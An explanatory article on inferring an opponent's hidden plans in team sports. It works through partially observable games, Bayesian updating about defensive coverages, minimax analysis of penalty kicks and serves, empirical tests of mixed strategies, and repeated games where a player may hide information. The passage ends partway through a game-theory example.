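# Predicting an opponent's hidden plans in team sports

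## What each side can and cannot see

Predicting an opponent's hidden plans means using what a team shows on the field to work out what it has decided to do next. The problem comes up in soccer, basketball, water polo, baseball and American football, and also in robot soccer and small simulated games. Coaches have always tried to do this by watching. Since leagues began recording every player's coordinates many times a second (*tracking data*), statisticians and computer scientists have also tried to do it with models. They took much of their vocabulary from game theory and artificial intelligence, where *partial observability* means that a decision-maker sees only part of what determines how events will unfold. An *intention* is what a player or team has decided to do next, and a *tactic* is a plan that assigns coordinated movements or duties to several teammates.

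Inside The Pylon's *Post-Snap RPO Reads* (2016) analyzes an American football play that shows most of the difficulty of predicting an opponent's plan. The Green Bay Packers have the ball against the New Orleans Saints. Curtis Lofton, the Saints' middle linebacker, stands behind his defensive line. On a run he must step up and fill a gap in the line, but on a pass he must retreat and cover the deep middle of the field. The Packers have chosen a run-pass option, a play with both a run and a pass built into it. Once the ball is in play, their quarterback, Aaron Rodgers, watches Lofton. He hands the ball to the runner if Lofton hesitates or drops back, and throws down the middle if Lofton steps forward. On this play, Lofton takes a few steps toward the run, and Rodgers throws into the space behind him for a large gain.

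A linebacker in Lofton's place can see where the linemen, the runner and the receivers stand, how fast and in which direction they start to move, and which way their shoulders and hips face. He cannot see the called play or the duty it gives each player, including the quarterback's duty to watch him. At the snap, when the ball came into play, nobody on the field could know whether the play would be a run or a pass, because that depended on Lofton's next step.

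### Three kinds of uncertainty

An observer in a team game may not know where some players are, what the other side plans to do, or how events that depend on the observer's own response will turn out.

Players drop out of view more often than a television picture suggests. Bekkers (2026), in *Wide Open Gazes*, built a map of what a soccer player can see at each instant. The map starts from a 120-degree field of vision in the direction of the head. Within it, visibility falls off along a bell curve, both with distance and with the angle from the centre of gaze:

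$$R = \exp\left[-c_r\left(\frac{d}{\sigma_r}\right)^2\right], \qquad A = \exp\left[-c_a\left(\frac{\theta}{\sigma_a}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $d$ is the distance to a spot on the pitch, $\theta$ is its angle from the centre of gaze, and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_a$ set the depth and width of vision. The factors $c_r$ and $c_a$ depend on the player's speed, so a sprinting player has a shorter and narrower view than a walking one. Every other player casts a shadow, which is wider when he is close or facing the observer and narrower when he is side-on. Multiplying these terms gives a visibility value for each cell of a 105-by-68 grid.

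For this map, Bekkers assumed rather than measured how a player's view narrows with speed, and used the angle of the head as a substitute for the direction of the eyes. The map still helped predict play. Bekkers took about 14,000 moments from 32 matches of the 2024 Copa América in which a player was waiting for a pass, and trained models to predict whether that player would end up controlling more valuable space after receiving the ball. A model with positions, velocities and playing roles reached an AUC of 0.744 (the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, where guessing would score 0.5). Adding the map's estimate of what the player had seen raised this to 0.788. Adding a count of quick head turns, the older measure of looking around, did not improve a basic model.

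A team's plans stay hidden even when every position on the field is known. *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains* (Nashed and Zilberstein, 2022) uses robot soccer as its running example. One shared vision system gives both teams the same information about the state of play, but each team chooses its plays in private. Nashed and Zilberstein divide everything relevant to the game into what the observer can see and what it cannot. They put plans, strategies and intentions in the unseen part, along with anything physically out of sight.

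In the run-pass option, Rodgers had not yet chosen between a run and a pass when Lofton had to act. Lofton could in principle have known Rodgers's rule, which was to throw if the linebacker came forward and hand off if he did not. A defender who knows that rule can predict how the quarterback will respond to each step he might take, but he cannot predict whether the play will be a run or a pass until he knows which step he will take himself.

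More cameras directly resolve only the uncertainty about where players are. Before the 2025 season, the National Football League (NFL) installed 32 cameras in every stadium. According to Sports Video Group's *NFL Deep Dive* (2025), they also support skeletal tracking, which records each player's posture. Such a system can locate everyone on the field without revealing the called play. Posture data helps indirectly, since the angle of a player's hips may be evidence of a plan, but he can turn his hips to mislead opponents, while he cannot fake his location. Cameras also cannot record a choice that the quarterback has not yet made.

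### The game written out

The standard mathematical description of such a contest is the *partially observable stochastic game*, a model in which several agents act over time, each with its own goal and its own incomplete view of the state. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, define it by seven parts. A reading from American football goes with each:

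- **Agents**, $I$. The 22 players on the field or, more coarsely, the two teams.
- **States**, $S$. One state is a full description of a moment: every player's position and velocity, the ball, the score and the clock.
- **Starting distribution**, $b_0$. The probability of each state in which the play might begin.
- **Actions**, $A_i$. What player $i$ can do next, such as run in some direction, block, throw or hand off. All agents choose at the same time, and the list of their choices is the joint action $\vec a$.
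- **Observations**, $O_i$. What player $i$ may perceive at one moment, such as the opponents in his field of view or a shout from a teammate.
- **Transition and observation probabilities**, $P(s', \vec o \mid s, \vec a)$. The chance that joint action $\vec a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and gives the players the observations $\vec o$. The same throw is sometimes caught and sometimes dropped, and a linebacker behind a tall lineman sometimes misses the handoff.
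- **Rewards**, $R_i$. What each agent gains at each step, for instance yards or points.

*Presenting Multiagent Challenges in Team Sports Analytics* (Radke and Orchard, 2023) treats soccer, ice hockey and basketball matches as *zero-sum* contests between two teams, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Players on the same team want the same result but do not see the same things. A model that treats a whole team as one agent leaves out this difference, so it cannot represent plays that fail because two teammates read the situation differently.

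The definition also fits games much smaller than football. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) study two agents that race for food on an 11-by-11 grid. Each agent moves one cell at a time, sees only the cells within a fixed radius, and cannot see through walls. An agent earns one point for reaching a piece of food, or half a point if both arrive together. Petran and Edelkamp argue that even in this game, the opponent's destination is the most important unknown, ahead of its current position. An agent that knows where its opponent is going can stop racing for food it is going to lose.

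A sport written in this form is still hard to solve, because a complete plan must name an action for every sequence of observations that might occur, and the number of possible plans grows very quickly. With only two actions and two possible observations per step, a player has 8 different plans of two steps, 128 of three steps and 32,768 of four. Bernstein and colleagues found a way to discard plans that can never be needed. On a test problem of that size, in which two agents share a radio channel, their program could plan four steps on a machine with two gigabytes of memory, while brute force managed three. Nashed and Zilberstein conclude that exact solutions are infeasible in all but the most special cases, and that approximate ones often still take too much computation. For real sports, the model is mostly useful for stating precisely who knows what.

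### Where the hidden plan goes

None of the seven parts is called "plan". Game theorists and computer scientists have two ways of adding it.

One approach is to treat the plan as a *type*, the private information that one player has and the other lacks. The idea goes back to Harsanyi (1967), who used it in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* to avoid an infinite regress. A player who does not know what his opponent wants must guess it, then guess what the opponent guesses about him, and so on. Harsanyi replaced this chain with an imaginary lottery that draws every player's private facts before the game. Each player learns only his own part of the draw, but all of them know the odds. In football, the lottery would assign the offence a play and the defence a coverage. Each side would know its own assignment and how likely every play and coverage was to be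 drawn.

Harsanyi's model fits team sports well but not perfectly. He separated *incomplete* information, where players do not know the rules or each other's payoffs, from *imperfect* information, where they do not know some of the moves already made. His lottery turns incomplete information into imperfect information. A called play is imperfect information from the start, since one side has already made that move in private. The model fits less well in assuming that both sides share the same odds. Brown University's *Bayesian Games* calls this common prior a strong assumption, and in sport it is clearly an approximation, because a defence estimates the odds from film of earlier matches, while the opposing coach picks plays deliberately and can change the mix when he suspects that the defence has worked it out.

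In artificial intelligence, a type is usually more than a label. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, describe it as a complete specification of behaviour, which gives the probability of each possible next action based on everything observed so far. By this definition, "this team is playing man coverage" is a set of predictions about who will follow whom. An observer with a list of types only needs to find the one that matches, which can take a few observations, whereas learning an opponent's habits from scratch can take very many. But the observer then depends on what the list contains. Albrecht and Stone cite experiments in a simulated pursuit game in which an agent did well without the true type on its list, as long as the list included a sufficiently similar one. A play unlike anything in the film would be a harder test.

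The other way is to make the plan part of the state. Bernstein and colleagues define an agent's belief as a probability distribution over pairs, each made up of a physical state and a set of plans that the other agents may be following. Each plan is a tree that starts with an action and has a branch for each thing the agent might observe, with a further action at the end of each branch. Rodgers's option is a small tree in which he takes the ball, watches Lofton, and then throws on one branch and hands off on the other. Rodgers's undecided action can then be represented as a fixed tree that is hidden from Lofton, who selects the branch by moving. Putting the plan in the state also suits plans that change during a play, as when two defenders swap receivers, because states change from one moment to the next, while a type in Harsanyi's sense stays fixed until the play is over.

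### Bayes' rule, with a coverage as the hidden type

However the model represents the plan, the observer assigns a probability to each possibility he cannot see directly. These probabilities are his *belief*, and he revises them with Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. A small example from American football shows how the rule works and how an opponent can make it less effective.

Defences cover passes in two main ways. In man coverage each defender follows a particular receiver, and in zone coverage each guards an area. Before the snap, the quarterback can get a hint of which he faces by sending a receiver jogging sideways behind the line and watching whether a defender follows.

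Suppose that this defence plays man on 25% of passing plays and zone on 75%, a round figure, since real shares vary between teams. Suppose also that a defender follows the moving receiver with probability 0.8 in man and 0.2 in zone. These two likelihoods are invented for the example. If the defender follows, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{man} \mid \text{follows}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.25}{0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.75} = \frac{0.20}{0.35} \approx 0.57$$

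Out of 100 plays, the defense is in man coverage on 25, and a defender follows on 20 of those. It is in zone on the other 75, and a defender follows on 15. The quarterback therefore sees a defender follow on 35 plays, and 20 of those are man, so seeing it raises the probability of man coverage from 25% to about 57%. If nobody follows, the probability falls to 5 in 65, or about 8%.

Now let the defence disguise its zone, by having a defender follow the receiver on half of all zone plays. The 0.2 becomes 0.5, and the same sight means much less:

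$$P(\text{man} \mid \text{follows}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.25}{0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.75} = \frac{0.20}{0.575} \approx 0.35$$

Zone is again the better guess. The defence plays man just as it did before, but it has brought the two likelihoods closer together, reducing their ratio from 4 to 1.6. At a ratio of 1, the quarterback would learn nothing and stay at 25%. If he hasn't noticed the change and still uses the old 0.2, he will put the chance of man at 57% when the right figure is 35%, and he will be overconfident on the plays the defence has designed to mislead him.

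Several cues together can give stronger evidence than one. If a second cue also had a ratio of 4 and was independent of the first given the coverage, the two together would raise the probability of man coverage to 84%. Real cues are seldom independent in this way, because a defence that wants to look like man coverage will usually position more than one defender to suggest it. An observer who treats each defender's position as independent evidence will count the same disguise more than once.

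### The player, the coach and the analyst

How well someone can predict an opponent's plan depends on where they stand and when they have to decide. At the end of the 2015 Super Bowl, the NFL's championship game, three people on the same side were in different positions to do this. The Seattle Seahawks trailed the New England Patriots 28–24 with under 30 seconds left and had the ball at New England's 1-yard line. Malcolm Butler, a rookie defender for the Patriots, intercepted the next pass and settled the game.

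Ten years later, The Ringer (2025) reconstructed the play with Butler and his coaches. Ernie Adams, the Patriots' research director, had singled out a pass that Seattle liked to call near the goal, in which one receiver gets in a defender's way while another cuts inside behind him. The Patriots practised against it that week, and Butler kept failing to stop it. During the game, his position coach, Josh Boyer, could see the whole formation from the coaches' box above the field and radio down to send Butler on, but he could not affect the play after the snap. When Seattle lined up in the formation from practice, Butler, at field level, had to ask a teammate which receiver was his.

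Butler's accounts of how certain he was differ. After the game, in NESN's *Malcolm Butler Knew Seahawks Were Passing Before Super Bowl-Winning Pick* (2015), he said he could tell from the quarterback's eyes and the stacked receivers that a pass was coming. He later told The Ringer he had thought the running back might still get the ball. The later version sounds more like a belief, and even a firm belief that a pass was coming would not have settled which route the receiver would run. Boyer admitted that if the receiver had broken outside, no defender would have been within ten yards of him.

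Between plays, a coach can consult a record of what just happened, which a player on the field cannot. The NFL issues tablets on which coaches and players review still images from the game in progress. According to the television station KIRO 7, the devices introduced in 2025 have no internet access and the league collects them after the game, but club analysts in the coaches' booths can use a dashboard that summarises which groups of players have been on the field. The NCAA, which governs college football, allows video of the current game on tablets but no analytics or data. In both settings, the coach can revise the odds for the next play but cannot act on a play once it has begun.

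The analyst with full tracking data has the most complete view and the least pressure. Radke and Orchard contrast this data with older event data, which lists thousands of events per match, such as passes, shots and goals, but not where the other players were. Tracking data includes everyone's position, typically in millions of data points per game. The analyst can also pause the play, rewind it and check how it ended.

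Most published models of opponents use the coordinates of all players at every instant, as an analyst would. No opponent has that information during play, so such a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well a defender could have predicted the same movement. It isn't a strict upper limit either, because a defender can use cues that coordinates leave out, as Butler did with the quarterback's eyes. One remedy is to filter the input, for example with a visibility map like the one Bekkers built, so that a model receives only what a given player could have seen. Petran and Edelkamp use the full record only after each simulated game, to label where the opponent was really heading, and they train their model on those labels. During a game, the model receives only what its own agent has observed.

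## Why a team gains by hiding its choice

The penalty kick in soccer is one of the simplest contests in sport in which a player gains by hiding a choice. One player shoots from 12 yards, and only the goalkeeper may stop the ball. The ball reaches the goal line in about 0.3 seconds (Palacios-Huerta, *Professionals Play Minimax*, 2003), less time than a goalkeeper needs to react and move into its path. The goalkeeper therefore has to commit to a side at about the moment of the kick, and the kicker has to choose before the goalkeeper moves. Game theorists call this a *simultaneous* choice because neither player learns the other's choice in time to use it. The contest is also zero-sum, since the kicker wants a goal and the goalkeeper wants to prevent one.

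### Solving the penalty kick

Palacios-Huerta collected 1,417 penalties from professional matches played between 1995 and 2000, mostly in Spain, Italy and England. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Data*, a set of slides for their game theory course, round his scoring rates as follows:

| | Goalkeeper goes left | Goalkeeper goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Kicker goes left** | 58% | 95% |
| **Kicker goes right** | 93% | 70% |

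"Right" means the kicker's natural side, which is the goalkeeper's right for a right-footed kicker. Palacios-Huerta swapped the labels for left-footed kickers and counted the rare kicks down the middle as kicks to the natural side.

No pair of fixed choices is stable in this game. If the kicker always goes right, the goalkeeper should go right too. But then the kicker should switch to the left, the goalkeeper should follow him, and so on. The players can avoid this cycle by each using a *mixed strategy*, a rule that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities.

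Let $k$ be the probability that the kicker goes left. His scoring chance is $0.58k + 0.93(1-k)$ if the goalkeeper goes left and $0.95k + 0.70(1-k)$ if the goalkeeper goes right. The first expression falls as $k$ rises and the second grows. A goalkeeper who knows $k$ will pick whichever is lower, so the kicker does best where the two are equal:

$$0.93 - 0.35k = 0.70 + 0.25k, \qquad k = \frac{0.23}{0.60} \approx 0.38$$

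The goalkeeper's probability of going left, $g$, follows in the same way. It has to give the kicker the same chance on both sides:

$$0.95 - 0.37g = 0.70 + 0.23g, \qquad g = \frac{0.25}{0.60} \approx 0.42$$

With these proportions, 79.6% of kicks score. The kicker can guarantee that scoring rate by going left 38% of the time, whatever the goalkeeper does, and the goalkeeper can keep it from going higher by going left 42% of the time. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of choices has an average result that one player can guarantee and the other can stop them from exceeding. This is the minimax theorem, and economists say that players who mix their choices in the proportions that give these guarantees "play minimax".

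Each player's proportions depend on how the other would respond. Suppose a kicker practises his left side until he scores 68% there, instead of 58%, when the goalkeeper guesses correctly. In the new solution, he goes left 46% of the time and the goalkeeper goes left 50% of the time. He now scores 81.5% on each side. His scoring rate rises on the right, even though his kicking there hasn't improved, because the goalkeeper has to guard the left more often. A player's success rates on the two sides therefore don't show which side is stronger.

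### What the secret is worth

If the goalkeeper always knew the direction in advance, the kicker would score 58% of the time on the left and 70% on the right, so he would do best to go right every time. Hiding his choice raises his scoring rate by 9.6 percentage points, or about one extra goal in every ten penalties. The goalkeeper also gains by hiding his choice. If he dived so early that the kicker could always see which way he was going, his best option would be to go left and concede 93% of the time.

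Most leaks are partial. Suppose the kicker keeps to his 38:62 mix, but something in his run-up gives the goalkeeper a cue that is right with probability $q$, whichever way the kick is going. When the goalkeeper follows a correct cue, the average scoring chance is $0.38 \times 0.58 + 0.62 \times 0.70 = 0.654$. When the cue is wrong, it is $0.38 \times 0.95 + 0.62 \times 0.93 = 0.938$. Together these give

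$$P(\text{goal}) = 0.654q + 0.938(1-q)$$

At $q = 0.5$ the cue is no better than chance, and the kicker scores 79.6% of the time. At $q = 0.7$ he scores 73.9% of the time, so a cue that is wrong three times in ten removes more than half of the gain from hiding his choice. Above about $q = 0.84$ he would score more often by always kicking right.

This formula assumes that the kicker does not adapt. If he knew about the leak, he could go left less often. Against a cue with $q = 0.7$, his best share of left kicks is about 21%, which brings his scoring chance back up to 75.3%. At that share, only 38% of the cues that point left come before a left kick. The goalkeeper was indifferent between the two sides at those odds in the original game, so the cue no longer gives him a reason to go left.

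Goalkeepers in Palacios-Huerta's sample seem to have gained very little from cues. When both players chose a side, the goalkeeper went the right way 52% of the time, and the two would have matched about 51% of the time if they had chosen independently at the same frequencies. Palacios-Huerta also tested whether each player's choice was linked to his opponent's choice on the same kick. He found a link for eight of 42 players at a lenient 20% significance threshold, and suggested that some might have been able to read their opponents. But about eight of 42 players would show a link at that threshold by chance alone. Experiments on how well people read a kicker's body are a better test of whether such cues exist.

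### Do professionals mix as the theory predicts?

Researchers can test two predictions of minimax play without knowing what the players were thinking. First, a player should succeed equally often with each choice he uses. If a kicker scored on a larger share of his shots to the left than to the right, he could gain by going left more often, and goalkeepers would respond until the gap closed. Second, his choices should form no pattern over time, because an opponent who noticed a pattern could exploit it.

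Palacios-Huerta tested both on the 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each faced at least 30 penalties. As a group, the kickers went left on 40.0% of kicks, compared with 38.5% predicted from the unrounded scoring rates. The goalkeepers went left on 42.3%, compared with a predicted 42.0%. The kickers scored on 81.1% of kicks to the left and 82.7% to the right. Three of the 42 players had success rates that differed between sides by a statistically significant amount at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about two such players.

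He tested for patterns over time by counting *runs*, which are unbroken strings of the same choice. A player who switches too often has too many runs, and one who repeats himself too often has too few. Two of the 42 sequences failed this test, again about as many as would fail by chance. The result surprised economists because people asked to invent a random sequence usually switch too often. Professionals had good reason to avoid patterns, since many keep written records of how their opponents have taken or faced earlier penalties.

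Top tennis players fit the prediction of equal success rates better than the prediction of random choices. In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, Walker and Wooders (2001) recorded 3,026 first serves from ten matches between top men, most of them finals of major tournaments. A server chooses between the receiver's left and right, and the receiver leans toward one side in anticipation. Walker and Wooders divided the serves into 40 groups, by player and by the side of the court he served from. Overall, the servers won 64% of points when they served left and 65% when they served right. The difference was statistically significant in only one of the 40 groups, where chance would give two. But the servers switched direction more often than they would have if they had chosen randomly, and chance is very unlikely to explain the excess across all 40 groups.

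Nobody could see which way the receivers had leaned, so Walker and Wooders could not calculate the ideal proportions as Palacios-Huerta did. They could only check whether the server succeeded equally often on both sides. They also chose long matches to have enough serves, and acknowledged that a match may last longer partly because both players are mixing well.

### What small samples miss

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it would have detected a difference large enough to matter. If a kicker takes 16 penalties to the left and 24 to the right and scores about 80% overall, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 25 percentage points between his two sides, so a test on his record cannot detect a real gap much smaller than that. One of the regular kickers in Palacios-Huerta's data scored on 93% of his 14 kicks to the left and 69% of his 26 to the right, yet the difference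 was not significant at the 5% level.

Testing the players together makes departures from ideal play easier to detect. If all the goalkeepers had picked sides with equal probability, Palacios-Huerta's joint test on the kickers would have detected it 70% of the time. Walker and Wooders ran a similar check with an invented but realistic game. If receivers had guessed left half the time instead of the ideal two thirds, servers would have won 68.5% of points on one side and 61.0% on the other. Walker and Wooders' joint test would have detected a gap of that size about 60% of the time.

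Kovash and Levitt (2009) argued in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* that earlier studies had been too small. They analysed 3,110,429 Major League Baseball pitches from 2002 to 2006 and 127,885 NFL plays from 2001 to 2005. They compared fastballs with slower or curving pitches, and runs with passes. Both predictions failed in both sports.

Pitchers threw fastballs about 65% of the time, and batters did better against them than against other pitches. Kovash and Levitt measured this with OPS, which adds how often a player reaches base to how many bases he gains per hitting attempt. On pitches that ended a batter's turn, OPS was .753 against fastballs and .620 against everything else. Part of that gap arises because pitchers throw more fastballs at points in the turn when the batter has the advantage. But batters still did better against fastballs when Kovash and Levitt compared only pitches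 from the same pitcher to the same batter at the same stage of the turn.

The value of a five-yard gain in football depends on the situation, so they estimated how many points a team could expect from each combination of field position, attempts remaining and yards needed. They then scored each play by how much it changed that expectation. Passes averaged about 0.075 points more than runs by the same teams in similar situations. On this evidence, offences should have passed more, or defences should have guarded against the pass more closely.

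Sample size does not explain everything, though. In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) analysed nearly half a million tennis serves from more than 3,000 matches. The ball positions came from Hawk-Eye, professional tennis's camera tracking system, according to NYU Abu Dhabi's *Experts Test Game Theory on World's Top Tennis Players*. Gauriot and colleagues found that the older statistical tests were not valid for samples that large and built a more powerful one. Men's win rates still fitted the theory very closely, and women's somewhat less well. Higher-ranked players came closer to the theory than lower-ranked ones.

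The difference between tennis and football may come partly from what researchers can measure. A tennis player either wins or loses a point, and Walker and Wooders showed in related work that he should play each point as if it were the only one. No one has proved the same for football. A team that is ahead may reasonably prefer a safe run to a pass that gains more on average but more often loses the ball. Kovash and Levitt measured expected points, not the chance of winning the game, so the advantage they found for passing doesn't necessarily mean that coaches are wrong to run as often as they do.

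### What it costs to switch too often

The evidence of patterns over time is harder to explain away. Kovash and Levitt found that an NFL offence was about 10 percentage points less likely to pass if it had just passed than if it had just run, in otherwise similar situations. Statisticians call this *negative serial correlation*. The tendency to switch was 14.5 points after a play that had gone badly, but only 2.5 after one that had gone well.

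Pitchers switched too, but less. Kovash and Levitt compared turns in which the same pitcher had reached the same stage against the same batter after throwing the same number of each kind of pitch in a different order. A fastball on the last pitch lowered the chance of another by 4.1 percentage points. Team executives estimated that a batter's OPS is about .150 higher when he knows a fastball is coming than when he knows it is not. Multiplying that by 4.1% gives a gain of about .006, or 10 to 15 runs over a season for a team whose batters use the pattern.

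For football, Kovash and Levitt assumed an average gain of 4.5 yards per play, which would halve if the defence knew whether a run or a pass was coming and rise by half if the defence was certain of the wrong one. They estimated that if the defence learned the odds were 60:40 instead of even, the average gain would fall to 4.32 yards. Over about 60 plays, the lost yards would cost the team roughly one point a game, or half a win a season.

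Kovash and Levitt's assumptions imply a much smaller loss. A run would gain 2.25 yards against a defence certain of a run and 6.75 against one certain of a pass. Moving a tenth of the way between those figures changes the gain by 0.45 yards, but their calculation used 0.9. With the smaller figure, the average falls only to 4.41 yards, so the loss is half what they reported. The odds they used are also too lopsided. If teams pass half the time overall, a 10-point difference between their pass rates after a pass and after a run means odds of about 55:45, which reduces the loss to around 0.02 yards per play.

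In *Serial correlation in National Football League play calling and its effects on outcomes*, Emara, Owens and colleagues (2015) instead measured how many yards teams lost by switching between runs and passes. They used 3,455 games from the 2000 to 2012 seasons and found the same excess of switching. After allowing for the situation and the teams, a run gained 0.14 yards more after another run than after a pass, and a pass gained 0.21 yards more after another pass than after a run. On second down, the second of a team's four attempts to gain ten yards, switching was more common and these differences grew to 0.24 and 0.45 yards. On third down they disappeared. The losses were modest compared with the average gains of 4.3 yards for runs and 6.2 for passes.

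These losses suggest that defences had come to expect a switch, because a pattern that no opponent noticed would not hurt the offence. Emara and colleagues doubt that tired players or the difficulty of inventing random sequences can explain why coaches accept the losses. They suggest that coaches may switch in order to *look* unpredictable to fans, reporters and club owners, many of whom would see three runs in a row as unimaginative. They reached this explanation by ruling out others and had no direct evidence of what coaches were thinking.

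### Professionals in the laboratory

If athletes learn to be unpredictable through their sport, they might carry the skill into other games. In *Experientia docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) had professional soccer players play a two-choice laboratory game with the same structure as a penalty kick. They reported that the professionals played very close to the minimax solution and that their choices showed no patterns over time.

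Wooders (2010), in *Does Experience Teach?*, reanalysed their data and disagreed. The professionals changed how often they chose each action during the experiment, whereas minimax play requires fixed proportions. A player who chooses an action too often at first and too rarely later can finish with the right total, so the overall frequencies made the professionals look closer to minimax play than they were.

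In *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, Levitt, List and Reiley (2009) could not reproduce the original result with new players. They tested students, professional bridge players, poker players at the World Series of Poker and 32 people from three American soccer clubs, nearly all of them professional players. None of the groups came close to minimax play. The poker players did no better than the students, even against a computer programmed to exploit predictable play. When asked afterwards what the card game had reminded them of, none of the soccer players mentioned penalty kicks.

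The laboratory results are weak evidence of how well those players take real penalties, but they suggest that athletes learn to vary their choices unpredictably in one familiar situation, by practicing against opponents who punish mistakes. A coach can't assume that a player who disguises his penalties well will also disguise his passes.

### From one pitch to a whole turn at bat

Most of these studies treat each serve, pitch or play as a separate game. This omits an important feature of baseball, where each pitch changes the situation for the next. A batter walks to first base after four *balls* (pitches outside the target area that he does not swing at) and is out after three *strikes*. The running total is called the count, and there are twelve possible counts before the turn ends.

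Ferrando and Kohn (2026), in *Baseball, An Extensive-Form Game-Theoretic Duel*, model the batter's whole turn as one *extensive-form* game, a tree of successive decisions. On each pitch, the pitcher chooses a fastball or a slower pitch and one of four locations, which makes eight options. The batter then decides whether to swing. He remembers every earlier pitch but does not know which of the eight options the pitcher has just chosen. The model represents this by placing all eight in a single *information set*, a group of situations that the player who must act cannot tell apart. Chance then decides the result, with probabilities that Ferrando and Kohn estimated from the league's tracking data.

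They prove that the game can be solved backwards, one count at a time. With $b$ balls and $s$ strikes, the value of the turn in expected runs is

$$V(b,s) = \operatorname{val}\left[\,p_{\text{ball}}\,V(b+1,s) + p_{\text{strike}}\,V(b,s+1) + \sum_x p_x u_x\right]$$

Here $x$ stands for a hit or an out on a ball put into play, $u_x$ is its value in runs, and all the probabilities depend on the pitch and on whether the batter swings. "Val" means the value of the resulting zero-sum game, an eight-by-two version of the penalty table. The solution starts from the counts at which one more ball or strike ends the turn and works back to the first pitch.

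How much a pitcher gains by hiding his next pitch depends on the count. In Kovash and Levitt's data, nearly 95% of pitches were fastballs at three balls and no strikes, but only 52% were at one ball and two strikes. At three balls and no strikes, one more ball puts the batter on first base, so the pitcher chooses a pitch he can control even though the batter can predict it. At one ball and two strikes, he can miss the target area without putting the batter on base, so he can vary his pitches more.

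A test of equal success should also include what a pitch is worth when the turn continues. Kovash and Levitt looked for such a delayed benefit from fastballs and found none. Where there was a difference, the batter did slightly better later in the turn after a fastball. Ferrando and Kohn's shortcut assumes that the count reflects everything that matters from the earlier pitches, but their order also matters if a fastball makes the next slow pitch harder to hit. Ferrando and Kohn also leave out foul balls hit with two strikes, which in real baseball can prolong a turn indefinitely.

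### How open play differs from a penalty

Palacios-Huerta chose penalties because they lack almost everything that makes other sporting situations hard to analyse. Each player has two or three options, both choose at the same time, and the result follows immediately, none of which is true of open play.

Choices in open play are sequential. A defender in soccer can wait for an attacker to commit and then respond, and the attacker can wait for the defender. In the Packers' run-pass option, Rodgers had no decision to reveal until the linebacker moved. The penalty game measures the value of hiding a choice at the moment of decision, but it doesn't cover when to decide. A player who can safely wait may not need to randomise at all.

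Choices are also partly visible. Before the snap in football, each side can see how the other has lined up and revise its plan. Emara and colleagues point out that their data cannot separate plays the coach called from plays the players changed after looking at the defence, so some of the recorded switching may be a response to what the defence showed. In open play, the $q$ of the leaked cue tends to grow as the players move, and a team may gain by keeping it low for another half second. It can also grow from one match to the next, as opponents study what a team has done before.

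Finally, a team has to share its secret among its own players, whereas a kicker can change his mind during the run-up without telling anyone. If a quarterback and a receiver each tossed a coin to choose between two routes, they would disagree half the time, and the throw would then go to an empty part of the field. A team therefore needs a random choice that all its players know and no opponent does, which is one reason football teams call plays in a huddle or in code. In soccer and basketball, where play rarely stops, teammates often have to coordinate by watching each other move, and opponents can see those movements too.

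## When using a secret gives it away

A penalty taker's secret lasts for one kick, but other secrets can stay useful beyond a single play. A soccer team may have rehearsed a corner routine that no opponent has seen, or a coach may have noticed that an opposing defender turns slowly to one side. The team gains by acting on such knowledge, but the opponent can then infer it from what the team did. *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2008) describes this as a trade-off between using information for a short-term gain and hiding it to keep a long-term advantage.

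The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out the basic theory in the 1960s, in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In their model, a lottery with known odds picks one of two zero-sum games, $a$ or $b$, and the players repeat that game for the whole contest. Only one player, the informed player, learns which game it is. In each round he picks a row of a payoff table while his opponent picks a column. Both then see each other's choices, but the opponent does not learn the score. Each player cares about his average result over a very large number of rounds.

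The informed player's best policy depends on the payoffs. Renault's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* gives three examples in which $a$ and $b$ are equally likely. In one the informed player should ignore what he knows, in another he can reveal it freely, and in the last he should reveal part of it.

### A secret worth ignoring

The payoffs to the informed player are

$$G_a=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_b=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

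A made-up soccer example makes the tables easier to follow. Suppose a team has rehearsed one corner routine, either to the near post (game $a$) or to the far post (game $b$). At each corner, the team plays the ball near (top row) or far (bottom row), while the defence guards the far post (left column) or the near post (right column). The team gains 1 if it uses its rehearsed routine while the defence guards the other post, and 0 otherwise.

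If the team uses its routine openly, the defence has to guess which post to guard at the first corner and guesses wrong half the time, so the team gains 1/2 on average. After that corner, the defence knows which post to guard, and the team gains nothing from later corners.

The team can instead ignore what it has rehearsed and choose near or far by tossing a coin. The defence then learns nothing, and both sides are in effect playing the average of the two tables:

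$$\tfrac12G_a+\tfrac12G_b=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&0\\0&1/2\end{pmatrix}$$

This game is worth 1/4 to the team in every round. The two policies have earned the same total after two corners, and ignoring the secret is better from the third corner on. Aumann and Maschler proved that no other policy does better in the long run.

### A secret that costs nothing to reveal

Now let the payoffs be

$$G_a=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_b=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

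The top row is completely safe in game $a$, and the bottom row is completely safe in game $b$. An informed player who always picks the safe row gets 0, the best result available to him. His opponent identifies the game after one round but can't use the knowledge. If the informed player hid the game by choosing rows at random, he would lose 1/4 per round.

Revealing the secret does no harm here only because the safe row gives the same result against both columns. Such cases are probably rare in sport. A team with an injured left winger can attack down the right, but a defence that notices can move players to that side.

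### A secret to reveal in part

In Renault's remaining example, the opponent has three columns:

$$G_a=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&2\\4&0&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_b=\begin{pmatrix}0&4&-2\\0&4&2\end{pmatrix}$$

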